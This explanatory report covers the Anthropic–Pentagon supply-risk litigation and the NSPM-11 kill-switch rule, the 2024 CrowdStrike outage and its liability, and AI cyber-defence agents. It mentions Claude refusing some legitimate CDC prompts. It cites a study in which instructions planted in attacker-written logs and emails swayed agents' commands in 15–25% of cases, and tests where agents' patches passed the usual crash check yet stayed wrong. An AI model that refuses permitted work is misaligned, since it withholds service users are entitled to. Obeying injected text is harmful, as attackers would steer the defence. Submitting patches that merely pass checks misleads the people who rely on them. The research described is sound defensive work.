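| Conduct the statute covers | Sabotage, malicious functions and other subversion | Also "manipulation", which needs no bad motive |
| Lack of advance notice | Breached due process | Lawful, because Anthropic could respond afterwards |
| Free speech | The Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
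| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, such as a supplier hiding malicious code in its product. Openly insisting on a contract term is not covert. Michael had warned of "backdoors" in his four-page risk memo, but the government backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining ground was distrust, which Michael linked in the memo to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found no sign that the Pentagon had considered less drastic measures, as the statute requires. Under her ruling, the Pentagon can still buy its AI from another company.

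In April, the D.C. Circuit had already declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the September opinion. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 act to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function. The test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic replied that it had no kill switch, but the majority thought this missed the point because the company shapes each new version of Claude through training and the military cannot keep using old versions for ever.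 The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower statute.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" in the 2018 act must mean something deliberately subversive and deceptive, because it appears alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On her reading, the act would not cover a company that honestly enforces a restriction the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

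The majority is right that motive makes little difference to a crew whose software has stopped working. But every developer shapes its models through training, so the majority's reading gives the Pentagon grounds to exclude almost any AI supplier it disagrees with. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Katsas said of Claude at the May hearing that "the model is unpredictable", noting that the problem is not unique to Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called it "a fundamental black box". These concerns are a stronger reason to keep the model out of weapons that fire without approval, as Anthropic had asked, than to distrust the supplier.

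On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November. That day Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would probably do so, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 act remains in force. The Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

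### The rule against kill switches

While the lawsuits were under way, the White House turned part of the Pentagon's position into general policy. NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum that also ordered a revision of the autonomous weapons directive, covers every supplier of AI to the military and intelligence agencies. It requires the agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system their personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

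The rule applies to a supplier's capability, even if the supplier never uses it, so a remote shut-off switch would breach it on delivery. The wording leaves some doubt about whether government approval can excuse a shutdown or only a modification. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) resolves this by applying "without prior approval" to disabling, degrading and modifying.

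On the facts Lin described, Anthropic already met the technical part of this rule, because it could not access or change a model once it was deployed. It is less clear whether its written limits on use comply. A contract term cannot physically prevent a use, but a supplier might ask a court to enforce the term, and an agency could regard that as a power to "prevent use".

The White House memorandum also requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, including contracts in which the company is only a subcontractor. An agency head may grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons such as operational need, and must report each exception to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

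The rule is most troubling when a model turns out to be faulty. Suppose a model helps an air-defence crew rank radar tracks, and its developer discovers after delivery that the model mistakes descending airliners for missiles. NSPM-11 allows the developer to warn the Pentagon but does not require it to. The developer can prepare a corrected model, but the government decides whether and when to install it, and the developer cannot withdraw the faulty one in the meantime. Agencies have a general duty to use reliable AI, but the memorandum sets no deadline for answering a warning and does not assign the decision to a particular official. A developer's duty to patch therefore becomes only a duty to offer a patch, which will also complicate any later claim that the developer should pay for the harm.

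Requiring approval still makes sense, because a supplier's unannounced update could break a system that has passed its tests, and a sudden shutdown could leave a base undefended during an attack. A better clause would keep the approval rule, require suppliers to report dangerous faults immediately, and give a named official a few hours to suspend the model or explain in writing why it should stay in use.

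### Who should decide

Hegseth's central claim was that a private company must not hold a veto over military operations. This is largely right, because voters cannot remove Anthropic's directors as they can a president, and a supplier with worse judgement could use the same kind of contract term to stop its software from defending an ally it disliked. Well-meant safeguards also misfire. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem.

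But refusing to sell a product for one purpose is different from commanding an army, because the Pentagon could buy another model for that purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. "Any lawful use" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons. A supplier that agrees to this term therefore agrees to whatever the directive later permits.

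Anthropic's best argument was that it understood the model. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowledge of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A developer may well notice weaknesses during training that a customer's tests miss. But Anthropic could not see what the military was doing with Claude, so it knew how the model might fail but not who depended on it. The Pentagon knew the missions and ran its own tests but had less insight into the model, so neither side could judge alone whether a use was safe.

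It is therefore important that a supplier can ask questions. In his memo, Michael treated an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor as evidence of risk. The executive had asked about Claude's part in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to it. Other suppliers may conclude that it is safer not to ask such questions.

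Contract terms are a weak form of oversight even when both sides accept them. They can set limits in advance, but Anthropic had no way to detect a breach or intervene while Claude was running. After a breach, Anthropic could have sued or stopped selling, but a bystander injured by a prohibited use would usually have no rights under the contract. The customer can also escape the limits by changing supplier.

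### What other companies accepted

The Pentagon had other suppliers. It already had Google's, OpenAI's and xAI's models for its GenAI.mil platform, and OpenAI announced a new agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a technical "safety layer". In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater", though as the head of a rival company he was not a neutral judge. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that the Pentagon also signed classified agreements with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

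Anthropic relied on a written promise from the customer. A safety layer could in principle block a dangerous request as it arrives, which would be a stronger safeguard if the Pentagon could not simply remove it. But NSPM-11 tells agencies to exclude the capability to "prevent use", which may cover a supplier-controlled filter that refuses military requests. The memorandum therefore makes both technical and written safeguards harder to maintain, and leaves the supplier able to do little more than warn.

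### What S. 4656 would require

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on 2 June 2026, three days before NSPM-11, that would make such warnings compulsory. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 4656, would require a reporting clause in the Pentagon's contracts with companies that develop or provide frontier models. It defines these as large general-purpose models that the defence secretary designates as significant for national security. New contracts would need the clause from 30 days after the bill became law, and existing ones within 90 days.

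A company would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model, an adversary's attempt to gain access, or tampering with its training data or safety filters. It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or "materially concerning" behaviour, such as deception or unauthorised autonomous action. The Pentagon would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees of Congress.

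This fills part of the gap that NSPM-11 leaves. The developer in the airliner example would probably have to report the fault, because the bill covers behaviour that seriously endangers military operations or personnel. A fault that endangered only foreign civilians would be harder to fit within its wording. Seven days is too long for a model that an air-defence crew uses every night, and the reporting section does not require the Pentagon to suspend or repair anything. Reports would go to the office of the under secretary for research and engineering, the office Michael held when he wrote the memo against Anthropic. A company may hesitate to report faults to that office unless the law also protects it from retaliation.

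The rest of the bill would put duties on the Pentagon. A senior official would have to approve each "high-consequence" use of AI after realistic testing and before deployment. Each use would also need logs that investigators can use, and an identifiable person or chain of command with the "practical ability" to stop it. High-consequence uses include autonomous weapons and cyber operations likely to have effects outside the Pentagon's systems. An agent like Chaos, which the autonomous weapons directive does not cover, would therefore need approval.

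The bill would also ban autonomous weapons, with exceptions similar to those in the directive. Supervised systems could still defend staffed bases and crewed ships against fast or overwhelming attacks if the defence secretary certified that the systems had passed legal review and testing. The bill omits the directive's exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles.

Another exception covers the "interception of surface-to-air missiles". Literally, this means intercepting missiles fired from the ground at aircraft, although the drafters may have meant interception by such missiles. On the literal reading, a system that automatically engages a ballistic missile heading for a city would have no clear exception unless an operator selected the target. Unless the Senate corrects this before passing the bill, the statute would create the problem with missile defence that Michael's account of the phone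 call raises. The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee on the day Gillibrand introduced it.

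## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines and grounded thousands of flights. CrowdStrike could change how its software behaved on computers around the world without asking the customers who owned them, whereas Anthropic could not change Claude once the Pentagon had installed it.

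CrowdStrike's Falcon is an autonomous defensive system. It monitors a computer for signs of attack and, if the customer has set it to do so, blocks malicious activity without waiting for approval. No AI decided to release the July update, and the update did not alter Falcon's AI models. But it changed what Falcon was set to detect, so by controlling the updates, CrowdStrike also controlled part of the system's pre-set limits.

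### How one file crashed the computers

CrowdStrike calls the program on each computer a sensor. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company tests new versions of the sensor's code internally, then releases them to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers can install the latest version or stay one or two versions behind.

Between sensor releases, CrowdStrike sends out Rapid Response Content, small data files that specify which patterns of behaviour the existing code looks for. Customers had no comparable control over these files. A hospital that kept its sensors two versions behind still received the July file, unless its version was older than 7.11, which came out in February.

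Version 7.11 of the sensor could detect attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in this feature. The file that defined the feature listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch caused no harm for months because every update accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never read it.

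One of the two sets of matching rules that CrowdStrike released on 19 July specified a value for the 21st field. The next time Windows notified the sensor about a named pipe, the sensor tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20. It read whatever was in memory after the list, treated that as an address, and tried to read from that address, which was invalid.

In an ordinary program, such an error usually crashes only that program. But part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor and block more. Windows stops the whole computer when kernel software fails in this way. Falcon also loads early at start-up so that malware cannot start before it. Many machines therefore loaded the faulty file and crashed again at each restart.

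Several checks should have caught the mismatch:

- CrowdStrike's developers ran 12 automated test cases on the new feature, but all of them accepted anything in the 21st field.
- A stress test in March used a rule designed to match any value, so it missed the fault for the same reason.
- An automatic validator examined the July update, but compared it with the definition, which listed 21 inputs, and not with the code, which supplied 20.
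- The sensor did not check whether the entry it was about to read existed.

Microsoft's certification programme tests each new Windows sensor with the data files current at the time, so it could not test a file that CrowdStrike wrote months later.

CrowdStrike released the July file without first running it on a working sensor. The company explained that it had trusted the validator, the March stress test and the four earlier sets of rules, which had all worked. Its engineers relied too much on an automatic check, much as Patriot crews had come to trust their software, though the engineers did not have to make decisions under the threat of an incoming missile.

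### The scale of the damage

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage*, Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices. That is an average of about 109,000 devices for each minute it was available. Doan and Day (2024), in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*, reported that this was under 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was still severe because CrowdStrike's customers include airlines, banks and hospitals.

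Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but a machine that kept crashing could not reliably download a correction. Someone usually had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* noted that this had to be done by hand unless an organisation's administrators could automate it. At 15 minutes a machine, repairing the estimated 8.5 million devices would take more than two million hours. By 29 July, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of its level in the week before the update.

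Estimates of the total cost are rough. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* refers to worldwide losses of "billions of pounds" without naming a source. The best-known individual claim is from Delta Air Lines, which reported $550 million in lost revenue and extra costs, less $50 million saved on fuel, according to KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*. Delta has an incentive to estimate high because it is suing for the money.

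CrowdStrike did not cause all of that loss. Delta took five days to restore its services, while American and United were almost back to normal within three, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's ageing computer systems and said Delta had turned down help. Delta's chief executive said that the airline relied on Windows more than its competitors did and that CrowdStrike had offered only free consulting advice (Fortune, 2024). Heavier use of Windows could account for some of the delay, but recovery was still partly Delta's responsibility, because a deployer that cannot function without a piece of software needs a plan for its failure.

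### Who has had to pay

Delta's 2022 contract with CrowdStrike caps CrowdStrike's liability and excludes consequential damages, such as lost revenue from cancelled flights. Such caps are common in business software. Without them, a supplier could have to cover every customer's lost revenue after a single mistake, so it would need to charge far more and might still go out of business. But a cap also means that the company best able to prevent the failure bears only a small part of its cost. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects any damages to come to "single-digit millions of dollars", less than 2% of the $500 million net loss Delta claims.

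Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, alleging that it had released the update without proper testing or a staged rollout and had installed it on Delta's computers "without its knowledge or consent" (complaint quoted in CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*). CrowdStrike replied that the contract authorised it to access and update Delta's systems, as ch-aviation reported. Both statements may be true, because a customer can agree in advance to receive updates without knowing about a particular one or having any chance to refuse it.

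On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to pursue its claim of gross negligence. This is Delta's most important claim because Georgia courts generally do not let a contract excuse gross negligence, so Delta could recover more than the contract's liability cap. The ruling relied partly on Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. CrowdStrike's own technical account supports that allegation, since any computer with the affected sensor would have crashed at the next named-pipe notification. The court has yet to decide whether skipping such a test was gross negligence or an ordinary mistake.

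Ellerbe also allowed a claim of computer trespass, which tests whether a general agreement to updates covers a change like this one. Reports differ on which other claims survived. Transportation Today wrote that she dismissed the claims of fraud, product liability and deceptive business practices, while ch-aviation listed potential fraud among the allegations she thought deserved further review. In its report for the quarter ending 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike said only that the judge had granted its motion to dismiss in part and that the two sides were still exchanging evidence.

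Some customers may have recovered money privately. CrowdStrike has made settlement offers to certain customers. It calls the amounts "immaterial" and expects its insurers to cover them in full. United Airlines' cyber insurer argues in a lawsuit with the airline that third parties have already compensated United fully, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. The public summary does not identify the third parties.

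A federal judge in Texas dismissed passengers' claims against CrowdStrike in June 2025. The passengers had no contract with the company, so a liability cap could not block their claims, but the Airline Deregulation Act overrides state-law claims related to airline services (CrowdStrike, 2025). Congress wrote that provision to spare airlines from differing state rules, and here it protected a software company. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal without giving reasons in *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026). Passengers have had more success against Delta, as a federal judge in Atlanta allowed a proposed class action over refunds to proceed.

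Shareholders also lost their suit, which alleged that CrowdStrike had concealed poor testing. Under securities law, they had to show that executives had deceived investors, and poor testing alone did not establish that. A&O Shearman's *Western District Of Texas Dismisses Putative Securities Class Action Against Cybersecurity Company* (2026) reports that the judge found only two statements plausibly false or misleading. He was not persuaded that the executives had intended to mislead anyone or had been severely reckless. Bloomberg Government's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026) reports that he remained unpersuaded by an allegation that they had put speed ahead of quality to raise profits. The shareholders did not appeal. By mid-April 2026, courts had also dismissed the remaining suits that shareholders had brought against directors on the company's behalf.

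The outage has still been expensive for CrowdStrike. Its *Commitments and Contingencies* note records expenses, after insurance, of $60.1 million and $117.7 million in two successive financial years, and the company recorded another $18.1 million in the following quarter. The total of about $196 million gives it a good reason to avoid another outage, although it is less than half of what Delta alone says it lost.

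American officials did not impose new rules on CrowdStrike. A House subcommittee questioned Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike executive, in September 2024, and he apologised. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission asked the company for information about the outage and about its accounting for certain sales. The Transportation Department investigated Delta over its slow recovery and its treatment of passengers. According to the encyclopedia article *Delta Air Lines v. Crowdstrike*, the department classed the cancellations as "controllable", which made the airline responsible for them. It closed the investigation in June 2026, as iTnews reported in *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*. The department had authority over the airline but not its software supplier, so it could not settle whether anyone should have tested the update.

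### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes it easier for some victims of faulty software to claim compensation. It replaces a 1985 law that left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The new directive explicitly covers software, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It applies only to products that reach the market after that date, so it cannot help anyone harmed by the 2024 outage.

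Liability under the directive is strict, so claimants need not prove negligence. They must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce after the sale, as CrowdStrike's update did in July 2024.

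CrowdStrike emphasises that Rapid Response Content is configuration data and "not code". That distinction would probably not protect a company in the same position, because the sensor's code was also at fault for failing to check the length of its list. The directive allows a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but that defence would be hard to use for a fault that a test on one computer would have exposed.

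Claimants also get help proving their case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant documents, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. A contract cannot exclude or limit this liability, so a cap like the one in Delta's contract would have no effect on an injured person's claim.

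The limits lie in who can claim and for what. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data. Property that people use exclusively for work and data that they use for professional purposes do not count. For a future outage like that of 2024, this would mean:

| Person or organisation | Loss | Claim under the directive? |
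|---|---|---|
| Hospital patient | Injury from treatment delayed by crashed computers | Yes, with proof that the crash caused the injury |
| Owner of a laptop | Family photographs destroyed by a crash | Yes |
| Airline passenger | A missed holiday | No, the loss is purely financial |
| Hospital | Staff time spent repairing computers | No, it is a business loss |
| Airline | Revenue from cancelled flights | No, it is a business loss |

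The patient gains most from the directive, which allows them to sue the software's manufacturer without having had a contract with it. The manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by pointing out that the hospital should have had a backup. Causation could still be difficult to prove, since a doctor would have to show that earlier treatment would have prevented the injury.

Most of the known losses in July 2024 were businesses' financial losses, which the directive would not have covered. These could arguably be left to contracts, because businesses can insure themselves and negotiate terms. But if even an airline as large as Delta accepted a low liability cap, a clinic or a small town is unlikely to get a better one. The directive also applies only after harm has occurred, while separate EU security rules for software products cover how manufacturers design and maintain them.

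### Slower updates or slower protection

CrowdStrike could have limited the damage with a staged release, in which a company sends an update to a small group of computers, watches for problems, and then moves on to larger groups. Suppose that an update crashes a share $p$ of the computers that receive it. The probability that it crashes none of the $n$ computers in the first group is

$$(1-p)^n$$

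The July 2024 update would have crashed almost any affected computer, so releasing it to just one of them first would probably have been enough to reveal the fault. For a fault that crashes one computer in 10,000, the first group needs about 30,000 computers for a 95% chance of at least one crash. That number is under 0.4% of the 8.5 million computers that failed in the outage.

Staging leaves the last customers to receive an update unprotected against the newest attack techniques for longer. If an update went to three groups first, with an hour of monitoring after each, it would reach everyone else three hours late, which is about six times the average breakout time that CrowdStrike reported for 2025. Shortly after the outage, CrowdStrike (2024) defended frequent updates on the grounds that they let its products adapt quickly to new threats.

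However, a three-hour delay matters only to customers who are attacked during those hours with a technique that the old content would miss. The rest of Falcon keeps working in the meantime. The July update was not obviously urgent, since it was meant to gather data on possible new techniques, and CrowdStrike had not sent out rules for this feature since 24 April.

A rough calculation also favours staging. If one update in 10,000 caused losses of $5.4 billion, and the first group caught it, staging would save about $540,000 per update on average. To cancel that benefit, the delay would have to allow more than $540,000 of additional damage per update. Few updates are likely to be that urgent, but one that stops a fast-spreading attack could be. The NotPetya malware, for example, did about $10 billion of damage worldwide in 2017, by a White House estimate. A company can release emergency updates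 faster and still run each file on a few real computers first, which takes minutes.

Letting customers control the timing of updates adds some protection, because a hospital can wait until an update has run elsewhere for a few hours. This works only if enough other customers install it first. The choice also moves some responsibility to the hospital, which may have to explain why it delayed an update that would have stopped an attack. Asking customers to approve the content of each update would achieve much less. The files are in a proprietary format that customers cannot readily examine, so they would approve updates with little understanding of them, much as Microsoft's digital escorts entered changes they did not understand.

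### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike corrected the specific fault within weeks. It made the sensor check the length of its list before reading from it, and changed its development tools to reject a mismatch in the number of inputs. It also began testing every new set of rules before release, instead of only the first.

The more important changes concern how updates reach customers. CrowdStrike now releases Rapid Response Content in stages, starting with a small trial group, and can withdraw an update between stages. Customers can choose when and where to install it and can subscribe to release notes. The company also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code and commissioned a review of its quality controls. The changes address most of what went wrong, but CrowdStrike adopted them voluntarily and chose its own reviewers, and no American law prevents it from relaxing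 these measures later.

Microsoft said the outage was "not a Microsoft incident" but sent hundreds of engineers to help customers recover, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*. In November 2024, Microsoft announced a Windows recovery tool that can repair computers remotely even when they cannot start normally, which would have saved much of the manual work of recovering from the outage.

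In June 2025 Microsoft announced that security companies in its partner programme would have to release updates gradually and monitor the results. Microsoft can enforce this to some extent because these companies need its cooperation to work closely with Windows, but it is a private company that sells a competing security product.

Microsoft also announced a preview of a way to run security products outside the kernel. A fault like the one in July 2024 would then be more likely to stop the security product than the whole computer. But software outside the kernel can monitor less of the system and starts later, which gives malware more opportunity to evade or disable it. CrowdStrike said in August 2024 that Windows still needed significant work before a robust security product could work without any kernel access.

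## AI agents that find, patch and block cyberattacks

CrowdStrike's customers chose in advance how Falcon should respond to an attack. A cyber defence agent instead chooses its own response from those its deployer allows. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) use this choice to distinguish agents from ordinary automation in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a paper for Canada's Balsillie School of International Affairs. By their definition, a script that always isolates a computer after a certain alarm is ordinary automation, however fast it runs.

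### One alert, step by step

Suppose a hospital employee types a password into a fake login page. That night an attacker uses it to sign in from an unfamiliar computer, then connects to a patient-records server that the employee has never used. Any of these events could be innocent, so the hospital's software has to combine them. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested one way of doing this in a simulated company. Each suspicious event receives a weight

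$$w = \frac{s}{1 + f/10}$$

where $s$ is the detector's score for the event and $f$ is the number of times a day that the same rule fires. An alarm that goes off constantly therefore counts for little. Each event then raises the account's risk from $r$ to

$$1 - (1-r)(1-w)$$

Suppose the hospital's detectors flag the late hour, the unfamiliar computer and the new connection. If each flag has a score of 0.8 and comes from a rule that fires ten times a day, each has a weight of 0.4. The risk rises to 0.4, then 0.64, then 0.78. Canale's system raises an alert at 0.7, so the third flag triggers one. The risk halves every six hours, so if an attacker waited six hours before the last step, it would reach only 0.59 and the system would raise no alert.

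The agent now takes over. Its tools in this example are those in Barnes (2026), *OpenSec*, a simulation for testing such agents.

1. It gathers evidence by searching logs, opening the alert and reading the employee's recent email, where it finds the phishing message. Nobody needs to approve each search, but the deployer decides beforehand which records the agent may read.
2. It infers a cause, in this case a stolen password. Canale's system requires the model to give a verdict, a confidence level and a list of the events it relied on, so that a person can check the reasoning against the logs.
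3. It chooses an action. It could isolate a computer, block an internet domain or reset the user's account, and here it picks the last two. A person in the loop would approve or refuse at this point.
4. It carries out the action. A person on the loop could still interrupt, but each command takes so little time that the chance may be theoretical.
5. It checks the result by searching for new sign-ins. If the attacker is still active, it returns to the first step. A person can review the case afterwards and restore the account if the agent was wrong.

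The agent can also close an alert as harmless, a decision that is easy to overlook. In the basic version of Canale's system, the model can do this whenever its confidence is at least 0.7, and no analyst sees the alert. A hospital that requires approval to isolate a laptop but not to dismiss an alert has no such check on wrongly dismissed alerts. These are harder to notice than a wrongly isolated laptop, because the laptop's user is likely to complain.

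The second step is also vulnerable because much of the evidence comes from the attacker, who can write text into an email or a log entry to mislead the model that reads it. Barnes planted misleading instructions in the simulated evidence. Crude ones almost never worked, but instructions written to fit the situation influenced the agents' commands in 15% to 25% of cases.

### Ranking actions by reversibility and reach

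The approval in step 3 matters more for some actions than for others, depending mainly on whether the deployer can undo the action and how many people it affects. The table ranks common defensive actions from least to most dangerous, with a suitable control for each.

| Action | Can the deployer undo it? | Who suffers from a mistake? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one internet address | Yes, in minutes | Users of sites at that address | Automatic |
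| Isolate one laptop | Yes, by reconnecting it | One employee | Automatic, with a list of exempt machines |
| Reset a user's account | Yes, but the user may be locked out for hours | One employee, and anyone waiting for that person's work | Automatic for ordinary accounts |
| Isolate a server or part of a network | Yes, but not the work missed meanwhile | Everyone who depends on it | Approval, unless an attack is spreading |
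| Install a software patch | Usually, though corrupted data may remain | Users of every machine that receives it | Tests, staged release and approval |
| Shut down an industrial controller | Restarting may be slow, and physical damage is permanent | Plant workers and the public | Approval by someone who knows the plant |

Japan's law on active cyber defence permits actions on computers outside the deployer's network. Such actions would rank near the bottom of the table because the deployer cannot see what else depends on those computers.

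Undoing a command does not always undo its harm. For example, if an agent disconnects a hospital's laboratory server, reconnecting it does not help a patient whose test result came too late. An action's place in the ranking therefore depends on the machine as well as the command, so an agent needs an accurate list of critical machines, which many organisations do not have.

Minor actions can also do damage when an agent repeats them. Blocking one address has little effect, but an agent can block 50,000 before anyone notices. In the CrowdStrike outage, technicians could repair any one machine, but not millions at once. Sensible rules would limit the number of automatic actions per hour as well as their type. The hourly limit would not slow the agent until the agent reached it.

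Industrial controllers are the hardest case. Yazdinejad and colleagues note that a power grid may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop a failure from cascading, which leaves no time for human approval. They also report that automatic responses on grids are normally limited to network measures, such as blocking traffic. Operators prohibit automatic changes to protective relays and physical switches. This is a reasonable compromise, because an agent can cut off an attacker's connection to a controller without deciding whether the machinery should stop.

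### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The best-known test of agents that write patches is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Its predecessor, the Cyber Grand Challenge, ended in 2016. The autonomous systems in that contest did not use language models, and the programs they attacked and defended were written for the contest and ran on a special operating system. The AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source software, including programs that hospitals and other critical services depend on.

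*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final. Seven of the original 42 teams took part, each with a system that had to work for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities, most of them written by hand so that no model could have seen them in training. Systems earned points for submitting an input that triggered a flaw, and more for a patch that fixed the flaw without breaking the program. Late submissions earned as little as half the points.

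According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% found and 25% patched in the semifinal a year earlier. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. DARPA also counted 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 11 of which the teams patched. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched.

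DARPA gave the average cost as about $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any successful submission, including a proof that a flaw exists or a correct verdict on a bug report, so $152 is not the average cost of a fix. The seven teams spent about $359,000 altogether, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched, although much of the money paid for teams to duplicate one another's work.

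The totals also combine seven systems, some of which were unreliable. The second- and third-placed teams' systems stopped working partway through the final. Another system produced more than 1,200 inputs that triggered the same flaw, then ran out of resources and crashed. Team Atlanta won by a wide margin largely because its system kept running. Reliability matters as much for deployment as the number of flaws found, because a system meant to run overnight without staff is of little use if it fails during that time.

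Accuracy varied even more. Zhang and colleagues judged 84% of Team Atlanta's patches and 79% of Trail of Bits' correct, but only 32% and 23% of those from two other teams. One team, Shellphish, had no incorrect patches. It filtered its patches strictly and tested each patched program with random inputs for five minutes before submitting, though it may also have attempted easier flaws. The scoring rules encouraged some of the carelessness, since a team whose submissions were half wrong lost only 6% of its score on a challenge, whereas incorrect patches would matter much more to a hospital.

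After the final, DARPA offered prizes for using the systems on important real software. The finalists had found 83 more vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA tracked how the teams worked with the software's maintainers, which keeps a person involved before an agent's patch is released.

### What agents can do in late 2026

The main constraint is now fixing flaws without breaking anything, rather than finding them. The Cipher Brief essay cites a report from early 2026 in which Anthropic said Claude had found more than 500 serious flaws in popular open-source programs, including many that experts had missed for decades.

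*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 agents patch software flaws. It transplanted 213 flaws from 32 real programs into newer versions of the code, so that agents could not just reproduce patches from their training data. This was a real risk, because on an older benchmark about a quarter of agents' patches closely resembled the developers' own.

The usual way to check a patch is to rerun the one input known to crash the program and see whether the program still crashes. The top three agents passed this check on more than 97% of tasks. When the researchers tried other inputs that exploited the same flaw, the pass rate fell to between 75% and 82%. When they also checked that the program still behaved correctly on ordinary inputs, it fell to about half. There were 67 tasks that no agent solved, and larger budgets did not help.

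An example from the older benchmark shows why the gap exists. A mistake in the part of a Ruby interpreter that prepares programs caused a crash in the part that runs them. The agent added a check where the crash occurred. This stopped the crash, but the interpreter could still use the wrong data and return a wrong answer without warning, which may be worse for a hospital than a crash.

PatchBench overstates how often agents fail on ordinary flaws, because Shen and colleagues deliberately chose flaws whose cause lies away from where the program crashes. OpenAI has also released stronger models since the tests. But the study shows that a patch can pass the usual automatic check and still be wrong, so deployers should not treat passing that check as approval.

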